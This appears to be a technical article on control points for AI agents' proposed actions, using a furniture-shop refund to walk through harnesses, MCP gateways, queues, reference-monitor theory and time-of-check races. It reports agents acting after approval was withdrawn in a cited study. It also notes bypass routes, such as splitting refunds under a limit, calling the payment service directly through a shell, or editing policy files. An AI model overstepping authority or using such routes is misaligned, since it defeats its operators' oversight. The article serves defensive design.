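# Control points for AI-generated actions in APIs, message queues and event streams

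## How an AI system's proposed action reaches the software that executes it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions, such as sending an email, changing a database record or moving money. The model only produces text, but some of that text is structured requests that other programs read and carry out. Until a request is carried out, it is a *proposed action*, and it often passes through several programs first. A *control point* is a place on that path where a person or a program can inspect, delay, change or block the action.

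A control point can work even when the model's judgement is poor. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents and treats the model as an unreliable component that may be manipulated by hostile instructions or may misunderstand the policy it is supposed to follow. The paper therefore places authority in the software around the model.

OpenAI added function calling to its API (application programming interface, a defined way for one program to send requests to another) in 2023. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that developers downloaded MCP's software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users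 in August were 98 times their January level, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

### From text to tool call

Take an online furniture shop. A customer paid 1,150 dollars for a desk and a chair, the chair arrived broken, and she asks the shop's support agent to return the chair's price, 420 dollars. The shop takes payments through Stripe, a payment company. In a fairly elaborate setup, the refund travels like this:

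```
model API → harness → gateway → workflow engine → message queue → worker → payment service → event stream
```

A smaller shop might send it straight from the harness to Stripe.

When the shop's program contacts the model API, it sends the conversation along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. As OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, the API inserts these definitions into the model's system message, so from the model's side a tool is more text to read. The model can then answer with a *tool call*, the usual form of a proposed action. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the central fields look like this:

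```json
{
  "id": "call_0187",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "payment": "pi_5501",
    "amount": 42000
  }
}
```

The amount is in cents, because Stripe's API counts in the currency's smallest unit. The `id` lets the shop's program match the result to this request. OpenAI's format is similar, but the arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the receiving program has to parse before it can check them.

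Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." This was more obvious in an older format, in which the model wrote an XML block into its ordinary output. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* advised developers to make the block's closing tag a stop signal, so that the model stopped writing and their own program could take over.

The model API can enforce the structure of a call. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls follow the schema, which rules out a missing amount or an invented field. It restricts the values themselves much less, so a schema that requires a whole number accepts both 42,000 and 4,200,000.

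A developer can have the API deliver the arguments piece by piece as the model generates them. A check that runs when only the first two digits of the amount have arrived would read the refund as 42 cents instead of the full amount. OpenAI's API sends a final event containing the entire call, so a check on the arguments should run after that event.

### The harness and the gateway

The *harness* is the program that runs the model in a loop, reads its tool calls and passes them on. In the loop Anthropic describes for tools that the developer's own program runs, the program starts by sending a request. If the response stops with the reason `tool_use`, the program runs the tools and sends the results back with the rest of the conversation. It repeats this until the model stops for another reason.

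A harness can do anything its developer chooses between reading a tool call and running it. Agentao, a harness built by Jin and colleagues, uses this interval to identify the tool, decode the arguments and then apply a *policy check*. A policy check is a decision to allow, deny or hold an action, and either fixed rules or another model can make it. In Agentao the outcomes are "allow", "prompt" (ask for confirmation) and "deny". Agentao *fails closed* on malformed calls and unknown tools, meaning that it refuses an action when it cannot complete the check. A harness that let them through would *fail open*.

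After a denial, Agentao adds a message about it to the model's context and continues the loop, up to a maximum number of rounds. The furniture shop's agent might then apologise to the customer, or it might propose splitting the refund into two of 210 dollars each. A rule that checks each call alone would not consider the total.

The harness can also set some of a tool's arguments itself instead of leaving them to the model. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for arguments that their program already knows. In its example, a program that already has the order number offers a `submit_refund()` tool with no parameters and supplies the number in code. If the furniture shop had done this with the payment number, a confused or manipulated model could still request a refund, but it could not choose another customer's payment.

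The shop's harness doesn't get this chance with some tool calls. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the tool has usually finished before the developer's program is notified of the call. A control point's *coverage* is the share of an agent's actions that reach it, and the harness's coverage here is incomplete.

The refund does go through the harness, which sends it to a *gateway*, a server between the harness and the tools that receives each request before forwarding it. If the shop uses MCP, the request looks roughly like this, with the opening lines and some required metadata left out:

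```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"issue_refund",
           "arguments":{"payment":"pi_5501","amount":42000}}}
```

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made two `Mcp-` headers, which name the method and the tool, mandatory for requests over HTTP. According to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), gateways can now route and authorise requests using these headers, without parsing the body. This is fast, but the headers don't include the tool's arguments. A gateway that reads only the headers can distinguish a refund from an order lookup, but it must parse the body to distinguish a $420 refund from a $4,200 one.

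The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require anyone to check the refund. When Microsoft introduced its own governance software for MCP in April 2026, it noted that the protocol had no built-in point for evaluating policy before a call runs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the request, and the server executes it. Microsoft was promoting a product, but the specification supports its claim. Model Context Protocol (2026) states that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in standards language is a recommendation, and leaves the form of user interaction to the developer. A tool can pause during a call to ask for confirmation, and since the July version this no longer requires keeping a connection open, but the tool's developer decides whether to use this feature.

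### Waiting for an answer, or storing the request

Suppose the gateway approves the refund and forwards it directly to Stripe. The gateway keeps the connection open until Stripe responds, then passes the response to the harness. This is *synchronous* delivery, in which the caller waits for the response. It suits automatic checks because a refusal can return over the same connection, so the agent gets the result immediately.

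Keeping a connection open while waiting for a reply works badly when a person has to review the action. For example, a shop may want a supervisor to approve any refund above 200 dollars, but the supervisor may have gone home. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, many programs along a connection impose time limits that make waiting impractical beyond a few seconds.

In *asynchronous* delivery, the receiving program stores the request, acknowledges it, and handles it later. MCP's Tasks extension works this way. The server creates a lasting record of the task before replying with a task ID. The client can use that ID to check progress, even after a crash or a lost connection. A task that needs a human decision moves to the status `input_required` and stays there until the client supplies an answer.

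To do this, the server needs something to store the task between requests and something other than the original request handler to do the work. The shop stores the task in a *workflow engine*, software that runs a multi-step process and saves its progress so that it can pause and resume. The refund process looks up the order, compares the amount with the 200-dollar limit, and pauses. When the supervisor clicks "approve" the next morning, the engine resumes the process and places a payment task in a *message queue*, a store of tasks, each normally removed once a worker confirms it is done. A worker is a program that takes tasks from the queue and performs them, in this case by calling Stripe.

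Storing the request gives the shop time to reconsider, but only if the software holding the request will cancel it when asked. In MCP's Tasks extension, a client can ask to cancel at any time. The server must acknowledge the cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the acknowledgement only confirms that the message arrived. To find out whether the refund went out, the operator has to check the task's final status or ask Stripe.

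### The payment service and repeated requests

In this example, Stripe is the *execution engine*, the software that carries out the action. For other actions, the engine might be a database or a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The worker's request contains the payment number and the amount, and Stripe applies its own rules before acting. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, total refunds on a charge cannot exceed the original amount, and the money can only go back to the customer's original payment method. These limits apply no matter what the model wrote or which earlier checks failed. An attacker who took over the agent could make it refund the wrong purchase, but could not send the money to a card of their choosing.

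The limits do not catch every mistake. Suppose the connection drops after the worker sends the refund request but before Stripe's response arrives. The worker has no confirmation that the refund went through, so it tries again. Or the worker crashes after calling Stripe but before confirming the task, and the queue gives the same task to another worker. Either way, the customer may receive two refunds totaling 840 dollars. Stripe's cap would not stop the second refund because the total is still below the 1,150 dollars she paid, but it would stop a third, which would bring the total to 1,260.

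The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the method for the first version of its API. The caller creates a unique key and attaches it to the request. Stripe saves its first response under that key, and if the same request arrives again, Stripe returns the saved response without issuing another refund. If the key is the same but the amount has changed, Stripe returns an error.

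The key protects the shop only if every attempt carries the same one, so the worker (or the workflow engine before it) has to create and save the key before the first attempt. Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it then treats a request that reuses a removed key as new. If a refund task fails on Friday and the queue retries it on Monday, the shop can therefore pay twice, even though every program used its key correctly. For an old task, it is safer to look up the payment's existing refunds before retrying.

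Pausing for approval can cause an action to run twice. When an MCP tool stops mid-call to ask for confirmation, the client resumes by sending the original call again with the answer attached. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* notes this risk and quotes US National Security Agency guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A refund tool that pays before asking for confirmation, or that starts over on the second call, could issue the refund twice.

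### Observing, delaying, changing and blocking

To *observe* an action is to read or copy it without stopping it. The shop's gateway might record each proposed refund and alert someone to the large ones. Observation needs only a copy of the request, so a program outside the request's path can do it, and the refund continues if that program crashes.

To *delay* an action is to hold it for a time, as the workflow engine does with the refund overnight. If the engine releases the refund automatically at nine the next morning and nobody has reviewed it, the delay has slowed the refund without making it any safer.

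*Changing* an action means passing on something different from what the model proposed. The supervisor might cut the refund from 420 dollars to 300 because the chair is repairable. The harness then has to report the new amount to the model, or the agent will tell the customer to expect 420. If the worker has already sent the original amount to Stripe, the request with the new amount also needs a new idempotency key.

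To *block* an action is to stop it from going any further. A program can do this only if the action passes through it, not if it merely receives a copy. Someone also has to choose what happens when the gateway's policy check is unavailable. If the gateway fails closed, customers wait for legitimate refunds, and if it fails open, every action goes through unchecked. A shop might reasonably choose to fail closed for a 420-dollar refund but fail open for an order lookup.

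### Records made after the effect

Once Stripe creates the refund, it sends the shop a notification called `refund.created`. The shop writes this to an *event stream*, an ordered, append-only record that many programs can read, each at its own position. The accounting program reads the entry and updates the books. Reading does not remove the entry, so it is still there a minute later when a fraud detector reads it and classifies the refund as suspicious.

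By then the fraud detector is too late to prevent the refund and can at best help someone undo it. Stripe allows some card refunds to be canceled for a short period, but only through its Dashboard, so the detector would have to alert a person. The customer may wait five to ten business days for the money, but the shop does not have that long to cancel. If the agent had instead emailed another customer's address to a stranger, no one could undo it.

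*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by what is possible at each stage. Before deployment, a developer can inspect the code but not the agent's actual behaviour. While the agent runs, a check can stop an action and record it. Afterwards, an investigator has only the records that survive, but these can show what happened and who was responsible, and the shop can use them to stop the next bad refund.

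Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that the record lacks, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the record contains. For example, if the shop's log lists every refund but not who approved it, nobody can tell from the log whether the 420-dollar refund broke the rule on supervisor approval. The log is also weak evidence if someone could have edited it without leaving a trace.

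Logging an action earlier does not necessarily do more to prevent it. Agentao's design requires the trace to record the permission decision before the tool's start, and the start before its completion or failure. An auditor can use this order to confirm that the decision came first, but the permission check is what holds the action back. A log becomes a control point itself when the execution engine must find an approval in it before acting. Some agents have a *shared log* of this kind, an event stream through which the agent's parts coordinate, including on whether an action may run.

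## What theory says a control point can enforce

The theory of control points goes back to at least the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A user with a low clearance might write a program to get at secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The check works even if the program is malicious, so the idea also applies to an AI agent whose next tool call nobody can predict.

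### What a reference monitor needs

Anderson requires that the monitor run on every request, that the programs under it be unable to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. The furniture shop's gateway could fail any of these requirements. If the agent has a shell and can read the shop's Stripe key, it can write a script that calls Stripe directly, and the gateway never receives the request. If the policy file sits in a folder the agent can edit, the agent can raise its own limit. If the check is a second language model, nobody can analyse it completely, however well it does in tests.

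Anderson used the size requirement to reject a real system. GCOS III, an operating system of the time, suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program did work for a user. The supervisor could be counted as part of the monitor, but with its supporting software the system contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

Researchers now use machine-checked proofs to verify monitors for agents. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy of 24 rules and uses a language model to write proofs that no permitted sequence of actions breaks any of seven safety conditions. Lean, a proof checker, verifies the proofs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor keeps an agent within its rules however the model behaves, provided that every action passes through the monitor and the monitor reads each one correctly. Verification does not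 supply missing rules, so the monitor in *Agenra* (2026), which has a verified core, cannot enforce a requirement that the developer left out of its policy.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, includes *complete mediation*, the checking of every request, among its design principles. The principle covers recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. So at the shop, the script an engineer runs on Monday to resend Friday's failed refunds needs the same check as the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

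### Rules a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes a monitor that observes each step just before it happens, records earlier steps and can stop the run. The monitor has no information about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens.

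Let $P$ be the set of runs that obey a rule, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. The rule is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

A run that breaks the rule does so at a particular step, and no continuation $\tau$ can make the run comply again. The monitor has to stop the run before that step.

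The shop's rule that refunds above 200 dollars need a supervisor's approval is a safety property. When the agent requests a 420-dollar refund without approval, the monitor compares the amount with the limit and blocks the call. It doesn't need a record of earlier calls.

Splitting the refund into three of 140 dollars would get past this rule, so the shop has to limit the total for the order, and the monitor has to remember what it has already allowed (amounts are in cents):

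```
on issue_refund(order, amount):
    if approved(order, amount) or total[order] + amount <= 20000:
        total[order] = total[order] + amount
        allow
    else:
        block
```

The monitor allows the first request for 140 dollars but blocks the second, which would bring the total to 280 dollars, over the limit. This rule is still a safety property, because it is broken at a definite call, but the monitor needs a record of earlier calls to check it. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents that use tools and handles a daily cap on transfers by keeping a running total for each recipient and day.

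Somebody still has to decide what counts towards the total. *Agenra* counts every attempt it permits, even if the outcome is unknown. That is the cautious choice, but a series of network errors could use up a customer's limit before she receives any money.

The monitor observes only one run, so it cannot enforce a rule about how different possible runs compare. Suppose the shop adopts a rule that the size of a refund must not depend on the customer's name. Ms Novak reports a broken chair and the agent refunds her 300 dollars. Nothing in that run shows whether the agent would have given Ms Smith 420 dollars for the same chair. Schneider makes this argument about information flow, meaning what an observer can infer from a program's outputs.

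The shop could enforce a stricter rule, for example by removing names from everything the model reads. Schneider notes that real mechanisms against information flow also enforce stricter rules, and that these may forbid harmless behaviour. The agent could no longer greet customers by name, and an email address might still reveal the name. The shop would need a test rather than a control point to find out whether the original rule holds. It would have to run the agent many times on the same complaint with different names.

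All such rules can also miss some ways of performing the action they restrict. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. If the shop's agent can also issue store credit or discount codes, a limit on `issue_refund` alone leaves it other ways to give money away.

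### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor that can only stop the agent has trouble enforcing a rule such as "a confirmation email follows every refund". Just after the refund, the agent has not broken the rule, because it may still send the email. If the agent crashes before sending it, the rule is broken, and the monitor cannot fix that by stopping the agent.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied more powerful monitors in *Edit Automata*. An *edit automaton* can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or hold actions back and release them later. They proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property of single finite runs, provided the delay does no harm. It withholds the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. In their example, a customer at a market takes apples and pays for them, and the monitor holds back whichever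 action comes first until the other occurs.

The shop could do the same by holding the refund in a queue until the agent has written the email, then sending both. A workflow engine also does this when it holds a refund until a supervisor approves it.

This fails if the agent needs the result of one action before it can propose the next. If the email must quote Stripe's reference number for the refund, the agent cannot write it until Stripe has made the refund. Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can enforce only safety properties, like monitors that can only stop a run, when each action must go through before the program continues and the program may attempt actions in any order. Ray reaches the same limit for checks that run before irreversible tool calls. Many tool calls return something the agent needs, so much of the extra power of edit automata applies only to actions that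 can wait.

Insertion may still help. The monitor could send a standard email itself after each refund. If the agent also sends one, the duplicate email is harmless, though a duplicate refund would not be. Deadlines are harder to enforce. "The email goes out within ten minutes" is a safety property, but Schneider's monitor cannot enforce such a rule because it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing.

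All of these results also assume that the monitor can detect a violation. Enforcing the rule "refund only chairs that are really broken" depends on someone or something judging a photograph. Ray shows that for any fixed body of information, there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking legitimate actions. A second model that reads the same photograph can bring a poor check closer to this limit but never past it. A damage report from the delivery company might move the limit because it adds information.

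### The gap between check and use

Approval and action often happen at different times, and the facts can change in between. Security researchers call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Suppose the shop's supervisor opens the case at 9:00, sees no earlier refund and approves the 420 dollars. At 9:02 a colleague, on the phone with the same customer, refunds 420 dollars by hand. At 9:05 the worker takes the agent's task from the queue and sends another 420 dollars. Stripe's cap doesn't stop the second refund because the total is still below what the customer paid, and an idempotency key doesn't stop it because the two refunds are separate requests.

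Automatic checks have the same weakness. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two requests for one credit each arrive together. Each check reads 9 and correctly allows its request, so spending reaches 11. The refund code above has this flaw if two copies run at once. Human review lengthens the gap between the check and the action from milliseconds to hours.

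Checking again just before an action reduces the time in which conditions can change unnoticed, but doesn't eliminate it. In a live test in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session queued a write to a file for approval, and a second session then changed the file. After approval, the software rechecked the user, the path and the permissions, but not the file's version, and overwrote the newer contents. Comparing versions first would have caught this change, but not one made between the comparison and the write.

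The remedy is to put the condition into the action itself. Suppose the shop keeps its own table of payments, with the current approval in the same row as the amount refunded so far. Before calling Stripe, the worker runs this command:

```sql
UPDATE payments
SET    refunded = 42000, approval = NULL
WHERE  id = 'pi_5501'
  AND  refunded = 0
  AND  approval = 'ap_31';
```

The database tests the conditions and changes the row in one indivisible step. If the colleague has already recorded a refund, `refunded` is no longer zero, so the command changes nothing and the worker sends the task back to the supervisor. If the command succeeds, it also erases the approval so that a second worker cannot reuse it. Web services offer the same check through a *conditional request*, which succeeds only if the object still has the version the caller specifies.

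The condition on `approval` matters as much as the one on the amount. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a deployment whose owner withdraws approval while the files stay the same. A version check still passes, so the service deploys software that is no longer authorised. The paper therefore requires the service to check both the approval and the facts behind it in the same step as the change.

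The shop's command protects only the shop's own table, and Stripe is a separate system. If the worker crashes after the update, the table may show a refund that never happened, so the worker has to check with Stripe before retrying. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) accepts a similar drawback to keep a failure from causing a second payment. Its system uses up an approval before acting, and the approval stays used after a crash. Staff must also make their manual refunds through the table, or complete mediation fails again.

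Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use permit for cases where one service holds the approval and another holds the data. The permit names the exact action and soon expires. The service making the change uses up the permit as it writes. Withdrawing the approval does not cancel a permit already issued, but its short expiry limits the remaining risk.

Common agent software does less than this. According to Santos-Grueiro, two popular agent frameworks, LangChain (in its approval feature) and OpenHands (in its developer kit), run approved calls without rereading the approval or the outside state. The same paper lists 17 flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval still counted after something had changed, such as a script being rewritten. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product executed, sometimes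 because the screen hid part of the command. A conditional write helps with those twelve only if the approval names the complete action.

Relying on the model to notice changes is risky. Santos-Grueiro gave agents tasks in which an owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The agents were told to act only while the approval and its conditions held. Without a signal of the change, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the agents received a notice of the change, these counts fell to 1 and 0. When they instead had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol used it and its count fell to 2, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 often didn't use it and its count fell only to 22.

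Services that checked authority when writing a change let no unauthorised changes through, but this was true by design because the study scored the runs by the same rule that the services enforced. The more informative results are that the services refused no legitimate changes and that the check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

Defences around the agent have done less well. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a test of 66 tasks and combined three defences: rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that merge the check and the use into one step. The combination reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

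### The cost of late review

The shop could instead let every refund through and have someone review them afterwards. If the agent completes *r* actions a minute and someone stops it *L* minutes after the first bad action, up to *r* × *L* actions finish in the meantime. At 12 actions a minute and a lag of 30 minutes, that is 360 actions. If every one is a mistaken refund of $420, the shop has paid out $151,200.

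The 360 refunds are an upper bound on the number of bad ones. If one refund in 50 is wrong, the reviewer finds about seven bad ones among them. But an attacker's instructions or a faulty prompt can make every action wrong at once, and the shop needs to plan for that case. The lag also has to include the time it takes to stop the work. If someone pauses the agent but leaves its tasks in the queue, the workers keep paying refunds.

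Shortening the review lag proportionally reduces the number of refunds that get through before review, so a five-minute lag would let 60 through. A cap checked before the action runs can do more. If the gateway allows at most 5,000 dollars of unreviewed refunds in any 30 minutes, 11 refunds of 420 dollars get through in that time instead of 360.

Whether 360 unreviewed actions are tolerable depends mostly on whether the shop can undo them. If the agent was sorting orders into categories and the shop kept the old values, a script can restore all 360 in seconds. Restoring them is no longer enough once the warehouse has shipped furniture according to the wrong categories, so the lag has to be shorter than the time before anyone acts on the result. Even one email that leaks customers' addresses is too many, so the check has to happen before the agent sends it. Refunds fall in between, since the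 shop can get some of the money back.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this trade-off in 1975 under the name *compromise recording*. Reliable detection can sometimes replace prevention. For example, an army that knows the enemy has seen its battle plan can draw up a new one. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the approach rarely suited computers, because a clever intruder could also erase the record of the intrusion. If that happens, no alarm is ever raised and *L* has no upper limit.

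## API requests: checks in the agent program, the gateway and the receiving service

In a synchronous call, a check that runs before the action has to finish while the agent waits. For example, a customer whose lamp arrived with a cracked shade wants her 150 dollars back, a smaller refund than the one for the chair. The amount is under the shop's 200-dollar limit, so no supervisor has to approve it and the whole call can finish while the connections stay open. The shop can stop the refund in the model API's response, in the harness, at the gateway or in the service that pays.

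### The model's response

A server placed between the model API and the harness can read the tool call before the harness receives it, along with the request that produced the call. That request normally includes the customer's complaint, the tool list and the results of earlier calls. A gateway further along usually receives only the call.

Google's semantic governance policies check an agent's tool calls at a gateway between the model and the harness. Pogorelec (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, that they were in preview. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the gateway intercepts the model's response and sends the proposed call, the chat history and the company's rules to a policy engine. A language model in the engine judges whether the call matches what the user asked for and obeys the rules, which the company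 writes in plain English. One of Google's examples is "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." If the call fails either test, the engine replaces it with a denial message in the format of that model's API, so the harness receives an ordinary text reply and has no tool call to run.

The engine can replace a call only before the harness receives it, and streaming makes this harder. Many agents stream the model's output so that the customer can read the reply as the model writes it. If the gateway passes on each piece of a tool call as it arrives, the harness has the complete call almost as soon as the gateway does, and a verdict one second later is too late. To block the call, the gateway has to *buffer* it, or store the pieces until the call is complete and the engine has judged it. The gateway could still pass ordinary text through, so the customer would notice only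 a pause. Holding back just the last piece of the call is riskier, because a harness that repairs incomplete JSON might run a call that lacks only its closing brackets.

Google avoids the problem by requiring agents to call the model without streaming. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed call produces either an error or no verdict. The engine also gives no verdict if the request's path is missing from the gateway's list, which needs an entry for each model API the agents use. The sample configuration sets `failOpen: false`, so the check fails closed when the engine cannot respond. This setting has no effect on responses that the gateway never sends to the engine, so if a developer switches an agent to an unlisted API, the agent's calls could go unchecked while the configuration still appears to fail closed.

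Each check requires a model call. In Google's sample log entry, checking one refund used 1,859 tokens, of which 1,816 were input. A long conversation would use more tokens, because the engine also reads the history.

Checking this early can also miss details that the harness adds later. Suppose the shop follows OpenAI's advice to fill in known arguments in code. The model calls `submit_refund()` with no parameters, and the harness adds the 150 dollars afterwards, so a check on the model's call can't apply a rule about the amount.

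### The harness's rules and hooks

The harness has the finished call, with every argument in place. Jin and colleagues define Agentao's permission decision as a function of four inputs:

$$D(t, a, s, p) \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{deny}\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ its arguments, $s$ the current state of the run and $p$ the policy in force. For the lamp, the inputs are `issue_refund`, a payment number with the amount of 15,000 cents, the state of the run, and the shop's rules. Agentao works through the policy in a fixed order and stops at the first line that applies:

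```
the action is on the built-in unsafe list          → DENY
the mode is read-only and the tool is not          → DENY
a deny rule for this particular run matches        → DENY
a rule of the host application matches             → that rule's outcome
a rule of the current mode matches                 → that rule's outcome
the tool requires confirmation                     → PROMPT
none of the above                                  → ALLOW
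```

The host application is the program that contains Agentao, in this case the shop's support software. The first matching host rule decides, so a rule that allows all refunds overrides a 200-dollar limit written below it. Deny rules for a single run come earlier in the order, so a broad permission cannot override them.

The last line matters when the shop adds a tool. Agentao refuses unregistered tools, but if a developer registers `issue_store_credit` without writing a rule for it or marking it as requiring confirmation, an ordinary run will allow any amount of store credit.

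The line between read-only tools and other tools depends on each tool being labelled correctly. MCP servers can supply these labels in a tool's *annotations*, which describe its behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A harness that accepted read-only labels from any server would let a server exempt its tools by mislabelling them.

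Rules that compare a few values take almost no compute. For more complicated checks, the developer can write a *hook*, code that the harness runs at a set moment. Agentao's pre-tool hooks can deny a call, turn an "allow" into a "prompt" or add restrictions for the project. The shop could write one that looks up the order and refuses the refund if the warehouse never shipped the lamp. This adds a database query to each refund, and the shop must also decide what happens when the query times out. A harness fails open if it runs the call when a hook returns nothing. A hook can also call a model, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a classifier that judges calls before they run.

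If the harness crashes, the loop stops and no further calls go out. A compromised harness is a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues assume that the harness, the host application and the operating system are trustworthy, and do not claim to protect against a compromised host. But an agent with a shell often runs under the same user account as its harness, so it may be able to edit the harness's files. Harness rules are also hard to keep consistent across a company. A company that runs ten agents on four frameworks has to write the refund limit four times and update all four copies when it changes.

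### One request through the gateway

A gateway on its own server is out of reach of the agent's shell, and one set of rules there can cover every agent that uses it. The gateway acts as an MCP server to the harness and as a client to the program that offers `issue_refund`.

The lamp refund reaches the gateway as a `tools/call` request with an access token. The gateway first checks whose token it is and whether it is still valid. The Model Context Protocol also requires servers to reject tokens that weren't issued for them, so a token for the shop's calendar won't work at the refund gateway.

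The gateway has to authorise the same request that the tool server will execute. Suppose a client puts the name `lookup_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. A gateway that checked only the header would allow the request, and a tool server that acted on the body would issue the refund. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch. Earlier versions of the protocol had no such rule. The specification advises gateways that enforce policy on headers to check the version header too, and to refuse the request if the version is too old or missing.

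A tool's developer can also have selected arguments copied into headers. If the refund tool's developer marks `amount` in the schema, clients must send a header such as `Mcp-Param-Amount: 15000` with the request, and the gateway can apply a limit without parsing the body. Otherwise, the gateway has to read the body to find the amount. This works for whole numbers, text and true-or-false values, so the header can carry an amount in cents but not one with decimals.

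The gateway then compares the arguments with the tool's schema. It rejects "150 dollars" because the schema requires a whole number, but it accepts -15,000 unless the schema sets a minimum. MCP requires tool servers to validate all their inputs, but a gateway that validates them first can apply one standard to tools from many developers.

The policy check comes next. If it refuses the call, the gateway can return a tool result marked as an error, which MCP clients should pass to the model so that it can correct itself. This helps when the model has written a date in the wrong format. But when a call exceeds a spending limit, a detailed message such as "refunds above 200 dollars need approval" reveals the limit to a manipulated agent, which can then stay under it. The shop can return a vaguer message and keep the reason in its own log.

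If the policy allows the lamp refund, the gateway attaches its own credentials and forwards the request. It can also inspect the result. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for MCP, for example, checks tool responses for hostile instructions before returning them to the agent. By then the tool has paid the refund, so the check can only affect what the agent does next. Disconnecting may not stop a refund in progress, because the MCP specification requires a server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation but only recommends that it stop work "as soon as practical".

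In Microsoft's own tests, typical rule sets added less than a millisecond per call, much less than the time a model takes to respond.

### Rules for the gateway

Microsoft's toolkit and AgentCore Policy, a product of Amazon's cloud business AWS, both apply fixed rules at the gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes two languages for writing them: Cedar for rules about a single request, and Dogwood for rules that also consider earlier ones. Google's product differs from both in several ways:

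| | Agent Governance Toolkit | AgentCore Policy | Semantic governance policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the rules | YAML, Rego or Cedar | Cedar or Dogwood | Plain English |
| What applies them | A program | A program | A language model |
| What the check reads | The agent, the tool and the arguments | The caller, the tool and the arguments, plus session history in Dogwood | The user's request, the conversation, the tool list and the proposed calls |
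| Outcomes | Allow, deny, require approval | Allow, deny | Allow, deny |

In Cedar, the shop's limit on refunds could look like this, with the gateway's address shortened:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:..."
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
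  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 20000
};
```

The `principal` is the caller, and the role comes from the access token. The gateway allows the lamp refund of 15,000 cents because it meets every condition. It denies the chair refund of 42,000 cents because AgentCore denies any request that no rule permits. It would also deny calls to the forgotten store-credit tool, which Agentao would have run. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and one rule cannot accidentally hide another as it can in Agentao.

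AgentCore cannot hold a refund for a supervisor to review. The shop can work around this by adding a second tool, `request_refund_approval`, which is permitted for any amount and connected to the workflow engine. The agent then has to choose the right tool, but if it chooses the wrong one, the request is simply denied.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only information about a request that a Cedar rule can normally use is the caller, the tool and the tool's input. The sample rule would permit a 150-dollar refund for a 40-dollar vase if the same order included an expensive table. It would also permit ten 150-dollar refunds in a row.

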